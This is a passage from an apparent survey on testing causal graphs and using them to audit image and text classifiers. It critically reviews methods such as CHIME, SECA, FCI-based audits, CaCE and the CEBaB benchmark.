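| Graph | What should be independent | Result | Estimated effect of grass |
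|---|---|---|---|
| farm → grass → cow | Farm and cow, given grass | Passes | 0.54 |
| farm ← grass → cow | Farm and cow, given grass | Passes | 0.54 |
| farm ← grass ← cow | Farm and cow, given grass | Passes | 0 |
| farm → grass ← cow | Farm and cow, with grass left free | Fails | 0 |

The three graphs that pass imply the same independences, so no number of photographs would separate them. But whether the model has a fault depends on which graph is correct. To choose between them, someone has to know whether cows go where the grass is or grass grows where people keep cows.

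Averin and colleagues give the general rule that two graphs imply the same independences if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same common effects of unlinked causes. The medical graph Asia shares its independences with five other graphs. Tests could settle the direction of five of its eight arrows, but not the arrow from smoking to lung cancer. In some of the equivalent graphs, lung cancer causes smoking, which any annotator could reject.

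### Testing the whole graph

Software such as the R package dagitty lists a graph's implied independences so that researchers can test them all. *Too threatened to try*, a study of research neglect in rays and skates, did this for a graph with 35 implied independences. One was that the depth at which a species lives is unrelated to the total GDP of the countries in its range, after accounting for the size of the range.

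Even a correct graph can fail some tests by chance. If each of 35 unrelated tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing, the chance that at least one does is 83%. The ray and skate study therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It also counted a failure only if a variable explained more than 5% of the variance. All 35 independences passed. Setting such rules in advance is good practice, but both make it easier for a wrong graph to pass.

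On other datasets, even well-established graphs fail many tests. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) took a consensus graph for data on 398 car models, with six variables and nine arrows, and found that the data violated half of the independences it implied. To judge whether such a share is high, they keep the arrows in place and shuffle the variable names on the nodes. Each shuffled graph implies the same number of independences, and testing them involves holding the same number of variables fixed, so the tests are about as error-prone as before. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the original.

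The car graph and a graph of 39 connected cloud services both did significantly better than their shuffled versions, although the car graph failed half of its tests and the cloud graph failed 22%. A graph of signalling between 11 proteins failed only 8%, but about 3% of its shuffled versions did at least as well. The share of failed tests is therefore a poor guide to how informative a graph is.

Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts who knew all the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On these three datasets, experts who knew 80% of the variables or fewer produced graphs that, on average, were not significantly better than shuffled ones. An expert can therefore know much of a graph and still not do significantly better than random, at least when the errors are like the simulated ones.

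The researchers call a graph "falsified" if it doesn't do significantly better than its shuffled versions. This is an odd use of the word, because a correct graph can fail for lack of data. In their simulations, some true graphs with 10 variables failed when there were only 10 observations.

The method also needs a graph with a distinctive pattern of independences. Ana's chain can be labelled in six ways, and the two with grass in the middle pass the same test, so a third of the shuffles do as well as the original. Eulig and colleagues calculate the share of equivalent shuffles separately and consider a graph falsifiable only if that share is no higher than a chosen threshold, such as 5%.

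A graph can fit the data better than its shuffled versions and still be wrong. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) proposes a stricter test, based on the principle that weak anomalies rarely cause strong ones. Suppose X is the only cause of Y in a graph. Y takes a value so extreme that it normally occurs once in 10,000 cases, while X takes a value that occurs once in 10. If Y responded to X in the normal way, a gap this large between the two would typically occur no more than once in 1,000 cases, so the arrow from X to Y is doubtful.

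Orchard and colleagues applied this method to a cloud application. Engineers often make a causal graph of such an application by reversing the arrows in the map of which service depends on which. The graph made this way did better than its shuffled versions in every scenario, but the outlier tests rejected it more often than false alarms could explain. Under heavy traffic, they rejected it for almost every anomaly. For a set of light measurements with a trusted graph, the rejections stayed within the expected false alarm rate. The tests require a disturbance and some knowledge of where it started, or at least of how many places it could have started in, and collections of photographs seldom provide either the disturbance or that knowledge.

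### How wrong graphs pass

Every testable independence comes from a missing arrow. A graph that links every pair of variables implies none, so it fits any dataset. The Asia graph has 20 missing arrows to test, but a graph drawn with the same error rates as Berenberg and Bagrow's crowd would have only 14. Crowds that accept too many links therefore produce graphs that are harder to refute.

Extra arrows that respect the true causal order do little harm, since adjusting for too many earlier variables mainly makes the estimate less precise. Leaving out a real arrow is worse, because the analyst may fail to adjust for a confounder. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) argues that wrongly excluded arrows are the main source of bias when researchers estimate effects from such graphs.

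Small samples make wrong exclusions more likely. The discrepancy of 248 that led to the rejection of Ben's graph came from 1,000 photographs. With 20 photographs in the same proportions, the discrepancy would be about 5, and the graph would pass because that is below the 5.99 threshold. Holding more variables fixed has a similar effect. Ten yes-or-no variables split the photographs into as many as 1,024 groups, so 1,000 photographs would leave about one per group and almost nothing to compare.

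The remedy in *A cautious approach* is to drop an arrow only if the data show that the association is smaller than a chosen limit. A test that finds no association is not enough. Among the grassy photographs, cows were 5 percentage points more common on farms, with a 90% confidence interval from about −3 to 13 points. Because the interval extends above 10 points, an analyst who set the limit at 10 could not yet leave out the arrow from farm to cow, even though Ana's graph passed the ordinary test easily.

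With continuous variables, the result also depends on assumptions about the shape of the relationship. Averin and colleagues report a proof by Shah and Peters that a test that limits false alarms for every possible continuous distribution has no power to detect any dependence. Analysts therefore have to make an assumption, such as that the relationships are linear. If that assumption is wrong, a correct graph may fail or a wrong one may pass.

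Hidden common causes can distort the tests. Suppose Ana's arrows are all correct, but good weather, which nobody recorded, brings photographers to farms and cows into view. Farm and cow will then remain correlated among pictures with the same grass, so the graph will fail the test. Adding a false arrow from farm to cow would remove the failure. Some algorithms, such as FCI, allow for hidden common causes and can leave open whether a link is causal or comes from a hidden common cause.

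Ana's graph also fails the test if rain both makes grass grow and affects where cows go. Grass is then a common effect of farm and rain, so farm and rain are correlated among pictures with the same grass. Because rain affects cows, farm and cows are correlated in those pictures too. But the test can't detect a hidden cause that affects only farm and grass, because the cow still depends on the rest only through grass. Ana's graph then passes even though the estimated effect of farms on grass is wrong.

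Effects can also cancel out. If farms attract cows by sowing grass and keep out equally many with fences, farms and cows will look unrelated even though farms affect cows in two ways. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a small sample, approximate cancellation is enough to hide the relationship.

### Finding the arrows that matter

The data can't settle every arrow in the graph, so researchers have to ask people about the rest. They can save effort by asking only about arrows that affect the result. *Press ECCS to Doubt (Your Causal Graph)* (Markakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this called ECCS, short for Exposing Critical Causal Structures. The user supplies a dataset, a graph and the effect of interest, and can mark arrows as certain or forbidden. ECCS then suggests the changes to the graph that would most alter the estimated effect, and the user decides whether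 each one is right.

In Ana's graph, only the direction of the arrow between grass and cow affects the verdict on the background-blind model, so that is the arrow to ask the annotators about. If they decide that it should point from cow to grass, the graph becomes farm → grass ← cow, which implies that farms and cows are unrelated. The counts rule that out, so either the arrow between farm and grass must also be reversed, or the graph needs a link between farm and cow.

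Testing changes to the graph one at a time can miss errors that take more than one change to fix. For example, a variable C may be a missing confounder that needs two new arrows, one to the cause and one to the outcome, and adding either arrow alone may leave the estimate unchanged. Markakis and colleagues tried two methods to address this. One searches through sequences of changes. The other starts from the set of variables used for adjustment, adds or removes one variable at a time, and works out which arrows would have to change to justify the new set.

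They generated random graphs and data, gave each strategy a randomised starting graph, and measured the error in the estimated effect after ten judgments.

| Strategy | Error compared with random suggestions | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Try every single change | 61.1% lower | 10.4 seconds |
| Search through sequences of changes | 8.5% lower | 114.9 seconds |
| Change the adjustment variables | 60.6% lower | 1.1 seconds |

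Markakis and colleagues found that, after ten judgments, the strategy that changes the adjustment variables gave an estimate that was off by 17% on average, even though the graphs were still about 18 changes away from the truth. An audit of one concept can therefore work despite many errors elsewhere in the graph, but those errors may affect an audit of another concept. The experiments used simulated data and don't show how well the method works when annotators give wrong answers.

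### Experts against algorithms

Causal discovery algorithms could in principle replace the annotators, at least for the arrows that data can determine. It is hard to say how well they work in practice because, according to Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025), researchers still evaluate new algorithms mostly on toy datasets with simple metrics.

*Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms* tested three algorithms on Alzheimer's disease data by comparing their graphs with a "gold standard" graph of eight arrows. Without background knowledge, two of the algorithms got four of the arrows at least partly right, and the third got two. Some of the errors were in the arrows' direction, as expected from the equivalent graphs above. Averaged over 100 resampled datasets, the algorithms' precision ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, so most of the arrows they drew were wrong by this standard.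 Because the standard also comes from expert knowledge, the comparison can't reveal mistakes that experts share.

A known causal effect makes a fairer benchmark. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, patients who regularly took their placebo survived longer than those who did not. The placebo should have no effect on survival, so a good adjustment should bring the difference close to zero. Murray and Hernán (2018) explain in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* that others had used this difference to argue that researchers can't generally adjust for whether patients take their treatment.

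In *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?*, Gururaghavendran and Murray (2025) tested whether a novice could use causal discovery to find suitable adjustment variables. They ran four algorithms on 39 characteristics recorded at the start of a trial, varied the settings as a novice might, and got 15 different sets of adjustment variables. Adjusting for characteristics at the start of the trial removed about 36% of the bias, similar to earlier published results. But when they also adjusted for changes during the trial, the variables selected by the algorithms left more bias than those chosen by the trial's experts. Only about half of the analyses were compatible with the known zero effect.

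The algorithms also required the user to make many decisions. Combining results from resampled data often produced loops, so the researchers adjusted for every characteristic that appeared as a possible cause of adherence or death in at least one sample. That rule may account for part of the remaining bias. The researchers advise people without detailed knowledge of causal discovery to use it only with an expert's help. The result comes from a single trial, and the "novice" was a set of choices the researchers made. Still, the task resembles an audit more closely than counting correct arrows does.

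Combining human knowledge with data looks more promising than using either alone. In *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, Ankan and Textor (2025) use independence tests to find pairs of variables where an arrow is missing or unnecessary, and ask an expert for the direction of each new arrow. In simulations, this method began to outperform purely data-driven ones once the expert got at least two out of three directions right. It is unclear whether ordinary annotators would be that accurate, because Berenberg and Bagrow ignored direction when they scored their crowd's causal links.

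Experts' errors matter less if their answers only guide the search. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) uses expert guesses to choose the order in which an algorithm runs its tests, not to replace the tests. This suits questions about whether a link exists. But when several graphs imply the same independences, the tests can't distinguish between them, so the expert's guess about direction still has to be right.

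### A graph that passes

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a graph to be right, according to *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*. Eulig and colleagues call a graph that survives their test "corroborated (but not verified)". How strongly a pass supports a graph depends on how many independences the graph implied, whether there were enough data to expose a false one, and whether the effect of interest is the same in all the equivalent graphs.

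To test whether a classifier uses grass to identify cows, an analyst has to add the model's output to the causal graph and test the arrow from grass to that output. The graph of farms, grass and cows alone, even if correct, can't distinguish the first section's two models, because both could have been trained on the same photographs and so have the same graph. Among pictures with a cow, a graph without the added arrow passes the test for the first model, whose answers don't depend on grass, but fails for the second, whose answers do.

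## Image classifiers explained through annotated concepts

To include a model's output in a causal graph, researchers need a table that lists the concepts in each image and the answer the model gave. People usually have to label the concepts, because an image file contains only pixels.

### Naming the concepts

*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) describes SECA, a system for building such a table. SECA first makes a saliency map of each image, a heat map showing which pixels the model's answer is most sensitive to. It does this with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several copies of the image, each with random noise added. Annotators then draw boxes around the highlighted things and name each thing and its attributes, such as "cross" and "blue" for part of an ambulance. Software merges spelling variants and synonyms and turns the annotations into yes-or-no columns.

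Annotators are necessary because a heat map shows where in an image the model is sensitive, but not which feature there it responds to. A bright patch on a spoon could mean that the model responds to the spoon, its silver colour or its oval head. Sani and colleagues had the same problem with pictures of birds, where the shape of a wing and its pattern occupy the same pixels.

SECA measures how strongly each concept correlates with the model's answers, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. To test the system, Balayn and colleagues stamped white dates on photographs of women and yellow dates on photographs of men, and trained a network to tell men from women. The top-ranked concept was a yellow year, with a V of 0.96. In another test, they gave networks further training on only three classes: tench (a freshwater fish), great white sharks and lobsters.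 SECA then linked tench with grass and trees, sharks with water and lobsters with plates, backgrounds it had not flagged before that training.

In these tests the researchers annotated 300 images per task themselves, to keep the ambiguity of crowd work out of the results. The tests therefore provide evidence for the statistical part of the method but not for the use of crowd workers as annotators.

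Correlations alone also can't establish whether the network used a concept. In one of the stamped datasets, "coat" correlated weakly with the network's answers (V = 0.19). Coats often appeared right next to the stamp, and they occurred in 13% of the women's pictures but only 2% of the men's, so the network may have used coats a little or not at all.

### Adding the arrows

In *CHIME* (Causal Human-in-the-Loop Model Explanations), Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022) try to settle such doubts with a causal graph. Like SECA, the method starts by having people annotate what SmoothGrad maps highlight in images. Each worker described five images, which took about ten minutes and paid £1.50. For every highlighted thing, the worker recorded a name, a colour, a shape and, where relevant, which part of the object was highlighted. The form suggested words but accepted others. The 58 workers produced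 565 annotations of 275 images, with only one worker describing each image.

In a master's thesis with the same title, Biswas describes correcting the spelling of the answers and changing "light green" to "green", "yellowgreen" to "yellow" and "greenyellow" to "green", while leaving "olive" unchanged. These small decisions affect the results, because splitting a colour between two names leaves fewer examples of each.

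The workers supplied only concepts. The researchers did not ask them whether one thing causes another, and so used none of the elicitation methods described earlier. They drew the arrows themselves and tried two ways of doing so.

One was a fixed template, which they based on common sense.

| Arrow | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Object → colour | A spoon brings its colour into the picture |
| Object → shape | A spoon brings its shape into the picture |
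| Object → model output | The model may recognise the spoon itself |
| Colour → model output | The model may respond to the colour |
| Shape → model output | The model may respond to the shape |

The other was an algorithm that looks at two variables at a time. It assumes that if X causes Y, the distribution of Y should have a similar shape for every value of X, even if its average shifts. It measures how much the shape varies in each direction and draws the arrow in the direction with less variation.

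This is a weak basis for drawing an arrow between yes-or-no variables. Any table of two such variables is compatible with either direction, so the direction chosen depends entirely on the algorithm's assumption. In the 1,000 photographs of cows and grass, the two variables are symmetrical, since 80% of grassy pictures contain a cow and 80% of cow pictures contain grass. The algorithm would therefore draw no arrow. It also never holds a third variable fixed, so it can't remove a link that exists only because of a confounder or a mediator. The thesis shows part of one resulting graph, in which round, oval and rectangular shapes cause the colour green. Biswas concedes that this is very difficult to interpret.

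### From arrows to effects

CHIME estimates effects by linear regression, with 1 for a concept that is present and 0 for one that is absent. For one object and one colour, the equations are:

output = constant + a · object + b · colour

colour = constant + c · object

In the template, the object causes both the colour and the output. CHIME therefore adjusts for the object when it estimates the colour's effect, b. It does not adjust for the colour when it estimates the object's effect, because the colour is a mediator. The object's effect is then a + b · c, its direct effect plus its effect through the colour.

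The second model in the cow and grass example fits these equations exactly, with the cow as the object, green as the colour, a = 0.50, b = 0.40 and c = 0.60. The template gives green the correct effect of 0.40. It gives the cow an effect of 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.74, but painting a cow into a picture would change the output by only 0.50.

The difference arises because the green belongs to the grass. The template would be right about the brown of the cow's coat, which comes with the cow. But it has no arrow for a colour that appears with an object for some other reason, such as where photographers stand or how someone chose the images. In each class, one of the colours that Biswas and colleagues planted was the background, so the template probably attributes some of the background's effects to objects.

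CHIME calculates all of these effects from existing images. Biswas states in the thesis that the project did not change an image's content to observe the outcome. In both documents, "intervention" refers to a calculation on the graph, and the accuracy of that calculation depends on the graph's arrows.

### Looking for planted biases

The main test used photographs of kitchen utensils, each showing one object on a plain background. Biswas and colleagues chose three classes and selected the pictures so that each class had its own colours, apart from a few deliberate exceptions such as a silver bread knife among the bronze cutlery. They then trained two networks on the pictures, the large Inception V3 and the much smaller SqueezeNet. The results for Inception with the template were as follows.

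| Class | Planted colours | Largest estimated effects |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner cutlery | Bronze cutlery on black | Bronze 0.74, black 0.32, knife 0.22 |
| Fish slice | Silver and black slices on green | Spatula 0.48, blue 0.47, guitar keychain 0.40 |
| Teaspoon | Silver teaspoons on yellow | Teaspoon 0.62, green 0.46, yellow 0.43 |

For cutlery, the two planted colours came first and second. For teaspoons, the planted yellow came third, just behind a green that nobody had planted there. For fish slices, the planted green was missing from the top five, and blue, which appeared in the backgrounds of some of the exceptions, came second. A few fish slices did look like a guitar keychain, so the keychain was not a data-processing mistake.

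The researchers set no rule in advance for what counts as a success, so it is hard to say how many of these results qualify. The paper describes the fish slices' background as green, while the thesis describes it as olive. When SqueezeNet's results for teaspoons included beige, Biswas suggested that beige has a yellowish component. If concepts are matched loosely enough, most lists of five will contain a match.

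Shapes were harder to find. For Inception, a square shape (0.29) was among the top concepts for fish slices and a rectangular one (0.17) for teaspoons. The rectangle planted for cutlery had an effect of only 0.09 and was not among the top five. For SqueezeNet, CHIME recovered none of the planted shapes with either way of drawing arrows. Biswas and colleagues point out that shapes are ambiguous to name, which is plausible, since many outlines have no common name.

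Biswas explains that the two-tone silhouettes in the utensil database preserve only the shapes from the photographs. Yet the leading concepts for the shape-biased Inception include steel, khaki, red and dark goldenrod, colours that can't have influenced the network if it saw only silhouettes.

The researchers also trained both networks on photographs of ants, bees and mantises that contained other, distracting objects. CHIME reported effects for a camera and a bicycle with bees, and for a dog with mantises. These may be real dependencies, but nobody had planted them, so there was no known answer to compare them with.

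### How much the test shows

A network may not learn a bias that was planted in its training data. Biswas and colleagues trained their networks until they were right about 95% of the time on most datasets, so their answers nearly matched the labels. Any concept that distinguishes the cutlery pictures from the rest will therefore correlate with the answer "dinner cutlery". A network that recognised knives and forks only by their outlines would have given nearly the same answers, and the regression could still have attributed those answers to the concepts bronze and black.

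Adjusting for the object helps only if the pictures include enough cutlery in other colours. The colour-biased set contained just 23 cutlery pictures, nearly all bronze on black. The saliency maps provide some independent information because they show workers areas that affect the network, but they can't separate a knife's colour from its outline because both are in the same place.

The estimates also depend heavily on the arrows. With the same network, pictures and workers' answers, the template gave bronze an effect of 0.74 and black 0.32, while the pairwise algorithm gave bronze 0.31 and black 0.41.

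Another problem is the small number of images. The thesis describes eight trained networks, two designs each trained on four datasets (colour-biased, shape-biased and unbiased utensils, and insects). If 58 workers described five images each, they covered at most 290 saliency maps, which is about 36 per network and 12 per class if divided evenly. For ants, a plastic box, a notebook and a leaf all had an effect of exactly 0.62, a tie that could easily occur if each concept appeared in only one or two pictures.

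Some effects are larger than 1, but an average causal effect on a probability can't be, because it is a difference between two numbers from 0 to 1. The dog had an effect of 1.27 on the answer "mantis", and with different settings a drinking fountain had an effect of 1.35 on "bee".

Regression can produce such values when it adjusts for several concepts. Suppose a network outputs "mantis" for a picture with no named concepts, something else when there is only a leaf or only a twig, and "mantis" again when there is a leaf, a twig and a dog. The regression assigns −1 to the leaf and −1 to the twig, so it must assign +2 to the dog to fit the last picture. Under the template, though, CHIME should not adjust the dog's effect for other objects, and an unadjusted effect could not exceed 1. Either the regression included more concepts than the template calls for, or the output was on some other scale.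 In both cases, the published effects are not differences in probability.

### Two further checks

Biswas and colleagues also tested whether the reported concepts could predict how the networks respond to new images. For each class, they took the five strongest concepts, found ten pictures of each through an image search, and gave these 50 pictures to the network. If bronze causes the network to predict "dinner cutlery", it should often make that prediction for pictures found by searching for bronze.

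With the template, the expected class was the network's first answer about 38% of the time and one of its first two answers about 72% of the time. The researchers describe this increase as significant. The thesis doesn't state how many answers the networks could give, but it describes three classes in each dataset, so three seems likely. Guessing among three classes would give 33% and 67%, and Inception without a planted bias scored 34% and 67%. The highest first-answer scores were 48% for the shape-biased SqueezeNet and 46% for Inception on insects, with error margins of about 9 points. If the networks did have three outputs, most of the results are barely distinguishable from chance.

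The other check tested whether the classifier gave the expected class more often for pictures of the five strongest concepts than for pictures of the five weakest. With the template, this was true in an average of 43% of comparisons for Inception and 57% for SqueezeNet. With the pairwise algorithm, the averages were 37.5% and 50%. A random ranking of the concepts would succeed about half the time, or slightly less because of ties. With the settings that produced the striking result for bronze, the colour-biased Inception passed none of these comparisons.

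Poor images may explain some of the failures. Biswas points out that a search for "colour green" often returns charts that show many colours. A better search might have given better results, but the published results do not support the claim that the top concepts cause the networks' answers.

The researchers list several limitations. Only one worker annotated each image, so inconsistent annotation could have produced some results by chance. The regression is linear, although the networks it is meant to explain are highly non-linear. A few hundred annotations also may not include the features a network uses. The thesis adds that some of the imagined interventions are hard to define, since, for example, the rectangular shape of a knife handle can't be removed from a picture without changing the handle.

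CHIME nevertheless shows that crowd workers can cheaply produce a list of candidate concepts, including ones the researchers might not have thought of. It provides only weak evidence that the estimated effects are correct, and it provides no evidence about people's causal knowledge because the workers had no opportunity to express any.

### Allowing for causes that nobody annotated

CHIME's estimates are correct only if workers named every confounder. Sani and colleagues drop that assumption by using Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which allows for hidden common causes. They also include the model's output as a node in the graph.

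FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link whenever the two variables are independent among cases with the same values of some other variables. It then uses the pattern of removed links to work out which way the remaining links can point. The only causal knowledge Sani and colleagues add is that the model's output can't affect what is in the image. They also assume that no effects cancel out exactly.

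The result can contain three kinds of link between a concept and the output.

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Concept → output | The concept affects the output, directly or through other variables |
| Concept ↔ output | The concept does not affect the output, and a missing common cause makes them correlate |
| Concept ○→ output | The concept affects the output, or there is a missing common cause, or both |

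If no link remains, the concept has no direct connection with the output. The double-headed arrow is particularly useful for an audit because it means that the concept does not affect the model's output, but something else in the pictures, which nobody has annotated, does.

Sani and colleagues demonstrated this with 5,000 artificial black-and-white images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a particular response more likely. Horizontal bars and circles made rectangles more likely, but rectangles had no effect on the response. Images with horizontal bars tended to lack vertical ones. A network predicted the response with 81% accuracy. Because the response was partly random, no classifier could do better than about 81%, given the probabilities the researchers used. The network had therefore almost certainly learnt to rely on vertical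 bars and circles.

The researchers then left circles out of the list of concepts, as an annotator might, and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the network's output. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and gave rectangles a double-headed arrow.

FCI could reach this conclusion because of the horizontal bars. They correlated with the output, but the correlation disappeared when vertical bars were held constant. If rectangles affected the output, horizontal bars would affect it too, by making rectangles more likely, and the correlation would remain. So rectangles don't affect the output. The output can't affect whether an image contains rectangles either, so their correlation must come from a common cause missing from the list, which in this case was the circle.

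The method clearly succeeds here, but the problem has four shapes, thousands of images and a convenient extra variable. Without the horizontal bars, FCI could not have ruled out an effect of rectangles and would have returned the ambiguous third kind of link. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that the method often gives only weak conclusions when the data can't rule out missing common causes.

### Birds and X-rays

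Sani and colleagues ran a test on real photographs, using a public collection of bird pictures that people had annotated with 312 yes-or-no attributes. They grouped the species into nine classes, such as sparrows, and selected 3,538 pictures so that the classes were about equally common. A network identified the class correctly in 87% of the test pictures. The researchers combined the attributes into 26 broader ones, because too many attributes would have left some combinations with few or no pictures.

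They ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original pictures. A link that appears in most samples is less likely to be an accident of which pictures were in the data. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most stable causes or possible causes of the network's answer. Most other attributes had no stable link to it.

These are sensible features for telling birds apart, but no one knows whether the network uses them. The researchers call their assessment subjective and say they have no expertise in classifying birds. If the network had relied on backgrounds, FCI could not have identified them, because the attributes described only the birds. At best, it could have drawn double-headed arrows to attributes that go with certain backgrounds.

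The second test used 239 chest X-rays, 120 of them from patients with pneumonia. The concepts were seven findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. A network distinguished the two groups with about 75% accuracy. The possible causes of its answer that appeared most consistently across 100 bootstrap samples were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung, and infiltration (a hazy area in the lung). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

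The way they chose the comparison group makes the result less reassuring. All 119 X-rays without pneumonia came from reports with no findings, so every X-ray that showed fluid around the lung was in the pneumonia group. Any network that can separate the groups will therefore give answers that correlate with the fluid, even if it relies on a metal token in the corner of the picture. The rule for including pictures also created a correlation in the picture agency's "rural" file from the first section.

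Some versions of FCI can represent such selection with additional kinds of link, but Sani and colleagues left these out as irrelevant to their purposes. The ambiguous link at least allows a missing common cause as an explanation. The plain arrow, which also appeared in some of the bootstrap samples, rules out both a missing common cause and an effect of selection.

This approach makes weaker assumptions than CHIME and draws weaker conclusions. It doesn't estimate the size of an effect, so it can't distinguish a network that relies heavily on wing shape from one that relies on it only slightly. It has a practical advantage for outside auditors, who can use it with only the network's answers, without access to the network itself. Both methods analyse pictures without altering them, so they struggle when two concepts nearly always occur together.

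### Changing the image itself

An auditor who can run the model can avoid this difficulty by changing one concept in a picture and recording how the output changes. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) developed an early version of this idea in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Their causal concept effect is the average causal effect of a concept on the model's output. Its value depends on how the concept is changed. For example, pasting a car into a photograph of a street is a different intervention from photographing the street after a car arrives, so the two can give different values.

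Goyal and colleagues doubt that adjustment can work for natural images, because nobody knows the complete causal graph behind them and researchers can't account for every confounder. They first used images that they could redraw exactly. Each image contained one red or green bar, and a network had to decide whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. The researchers varied how closely colour matched direction, then changed the colour of each bar and recorded the difference in the network's output.

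| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Actual effect of colour | Raw difference between red and green | Estimate from generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

In a separate run, 90% of the horizontal bars and only 10% of the vertical ones were red. Given enough training data, the network still ignored colour completely. This matters for any test with planted biases, because an explanation method that reported colour as important to that network would appear to have found the planted bias but would be wrong. Goyal and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing their estimates with the measured effect rather than with the planted correlation. Biswas and colleagues could have done something similar, because changing the plain background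 behind a spoon is fairly easy.

Most photographs are harder to redraw, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, one that compresses an image into a short code and one that rebuilds an image from the code. They also gave both networks the image's class and a label for whether the concept was present. To estimate a concept's effect, they generated two images from the same code and class, one with the concept and one without, and compared the classifier's outputs. The last column of the table shows that this worked well for the bars.

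The method also worked on more realistic images. The researchers pasted an object into 99% of the pictures of bathrooms and 1% of the pictures of showers. The method estimated the object's effect on the answer "bathroom" at 0.65, while the actual effect was 0.69 and the raw difference was 0.84. The researchers had to choose two kinds of room that are easy to confuse, because when the classes were easy to tell apart, the object did not affect the network's answers, however often it appeared in one class. This agrees with Sreekumar and Boddeti's finding that networks are less likely to learn a misleading feature when the true one is easy to learn.

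A second version of the method starts from a real picture and generates only its altered counterpart, so an auditor can examine particular images, such as those the model gets wrong. But it estimated an effect of only 0.35 for the object in the bathrooms and 0.30 for the bars whose actual effect was 0.58. Both estimates are about half the right value, so an auditor could seriously underestimate how much a model relies on a spurious correlation.

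Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell women from men in photographs of celebrities, using a set in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde. The actual effect of blonde hair on the network's output was unknown, but they estimated it at 0.59 or 0.51, depending on the version of their method. A different image generator, known for realistic changes of hair colour, gave 0.52. The raw difference between photographs with and without blonde hair was 0.75. The agreement between the estimates is encouraging, but both generators learnt from photographs and could share errors.

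The image generator can learn the same correlations as the model under test. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in its training data, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle, and the measured effect of the bicycle will include the car's effect. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that switching the class itself changes the output greatly and that switching a meaningless random label does not change it. On coloured digits, the first check gave 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 and the second gave 0.003. They caution that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

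Researchers who edit an image do not need a graph to choose adjustment variables, but they still need causal judgment. Goyal and colleagues consider a network that recognises doctors, and ask how its output depends on whether the doctor is a man. They write that the ideal edit would replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and position, but someone still has to decide whether her hair may be longer. Sani and colleagues face a similar decision with X-rays, because adding fluid around a lung should also change whatever the fluid would change in a real chest, and nothing else. To make either edit, researchers need to know which features depend on the one they are changing, and people who know the subject could tell them.

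## Texts rewritten one concept at a time

Changing one fact in a text is usually easier than changing one feature of a photograph. In a restaurant review, an editor can make a rude waiter friendly by changing a few words, without altering what the review says about the food. If researchers run a model on both versions, the difference in its output is the effect of the edit. They can then score explanation methods by how closely the methods estimate this effect without seeing the edited text.

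*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the design with the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." In one edited version, the waiter is friendly. Suppose a model sorts reviews into bad, mixed and good. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Bad | Mixed | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the original review | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Output for the edited review | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
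| Reference effect (edited minus original) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Estimate from a matched review | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Estimate from raw averages | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.6 |

The matched estimate replaces the edited text with a real review from another person that praises the service and agrees with the original about everything else. The raw estimate is the model's average output for all reviews that praise the service, minus its average for all those that complain about it. The raw estimate is less accurate than the matched one because restaurants with friendly waiters also tend to serve better food.

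The error of an explanation method is its average distance from the reference effects over N pairs of texts:

Error = (1/N) Σ distance(reference effect, estimated effect)

With straight-line distance, the matched estimate is off by 0.14 and the raw one by 0.49. Abraham and colleagues also use a distance that ignores the effect's size and another that ignores its direction. Averaging the reference effects over many reviews gives the causal concept effect from the previous section.

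The editor writes the new text, and the researchers assume that it differs from the original only in how it describes the service. They measure the reference effect on the model.

### Edits written by people

CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews edited one concept at a time. Crowdworkers edited real reviews from the booking website OpenTable, each with a goal such as making the food sound bad or removing any mention of it. To check each edit, five workers labelled the text as positive, negative or unknown on food, service, ambiance and noise. Five also rated the whole text from one to five stars. The edits expanded the collection from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts.

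The researchers drew the causal graph themselves. In it, the diner's situation affects all four concepts, the concepts affect the text, and the text determines the model's output. The concepts correlate because they share a cause, but none of them affects another. To estimate the effect of service, an analyst should therefore adjust for the other three concepts.

Abraham and colleagues tested six explanation methods against a simple baseline, which picks a random review with the same four labels as the edited text would have. Most of the methods could not beat it. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) later wrote in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* that the best performers were the baseline and S-Learner, which fits a regression of the model's output on all the concept labels. Both take the other concepts into account. CausaLM, which retrains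 a copy of the language model to remove one concept, also does this but was not among the best.

### Why ignoring the graph can mislead

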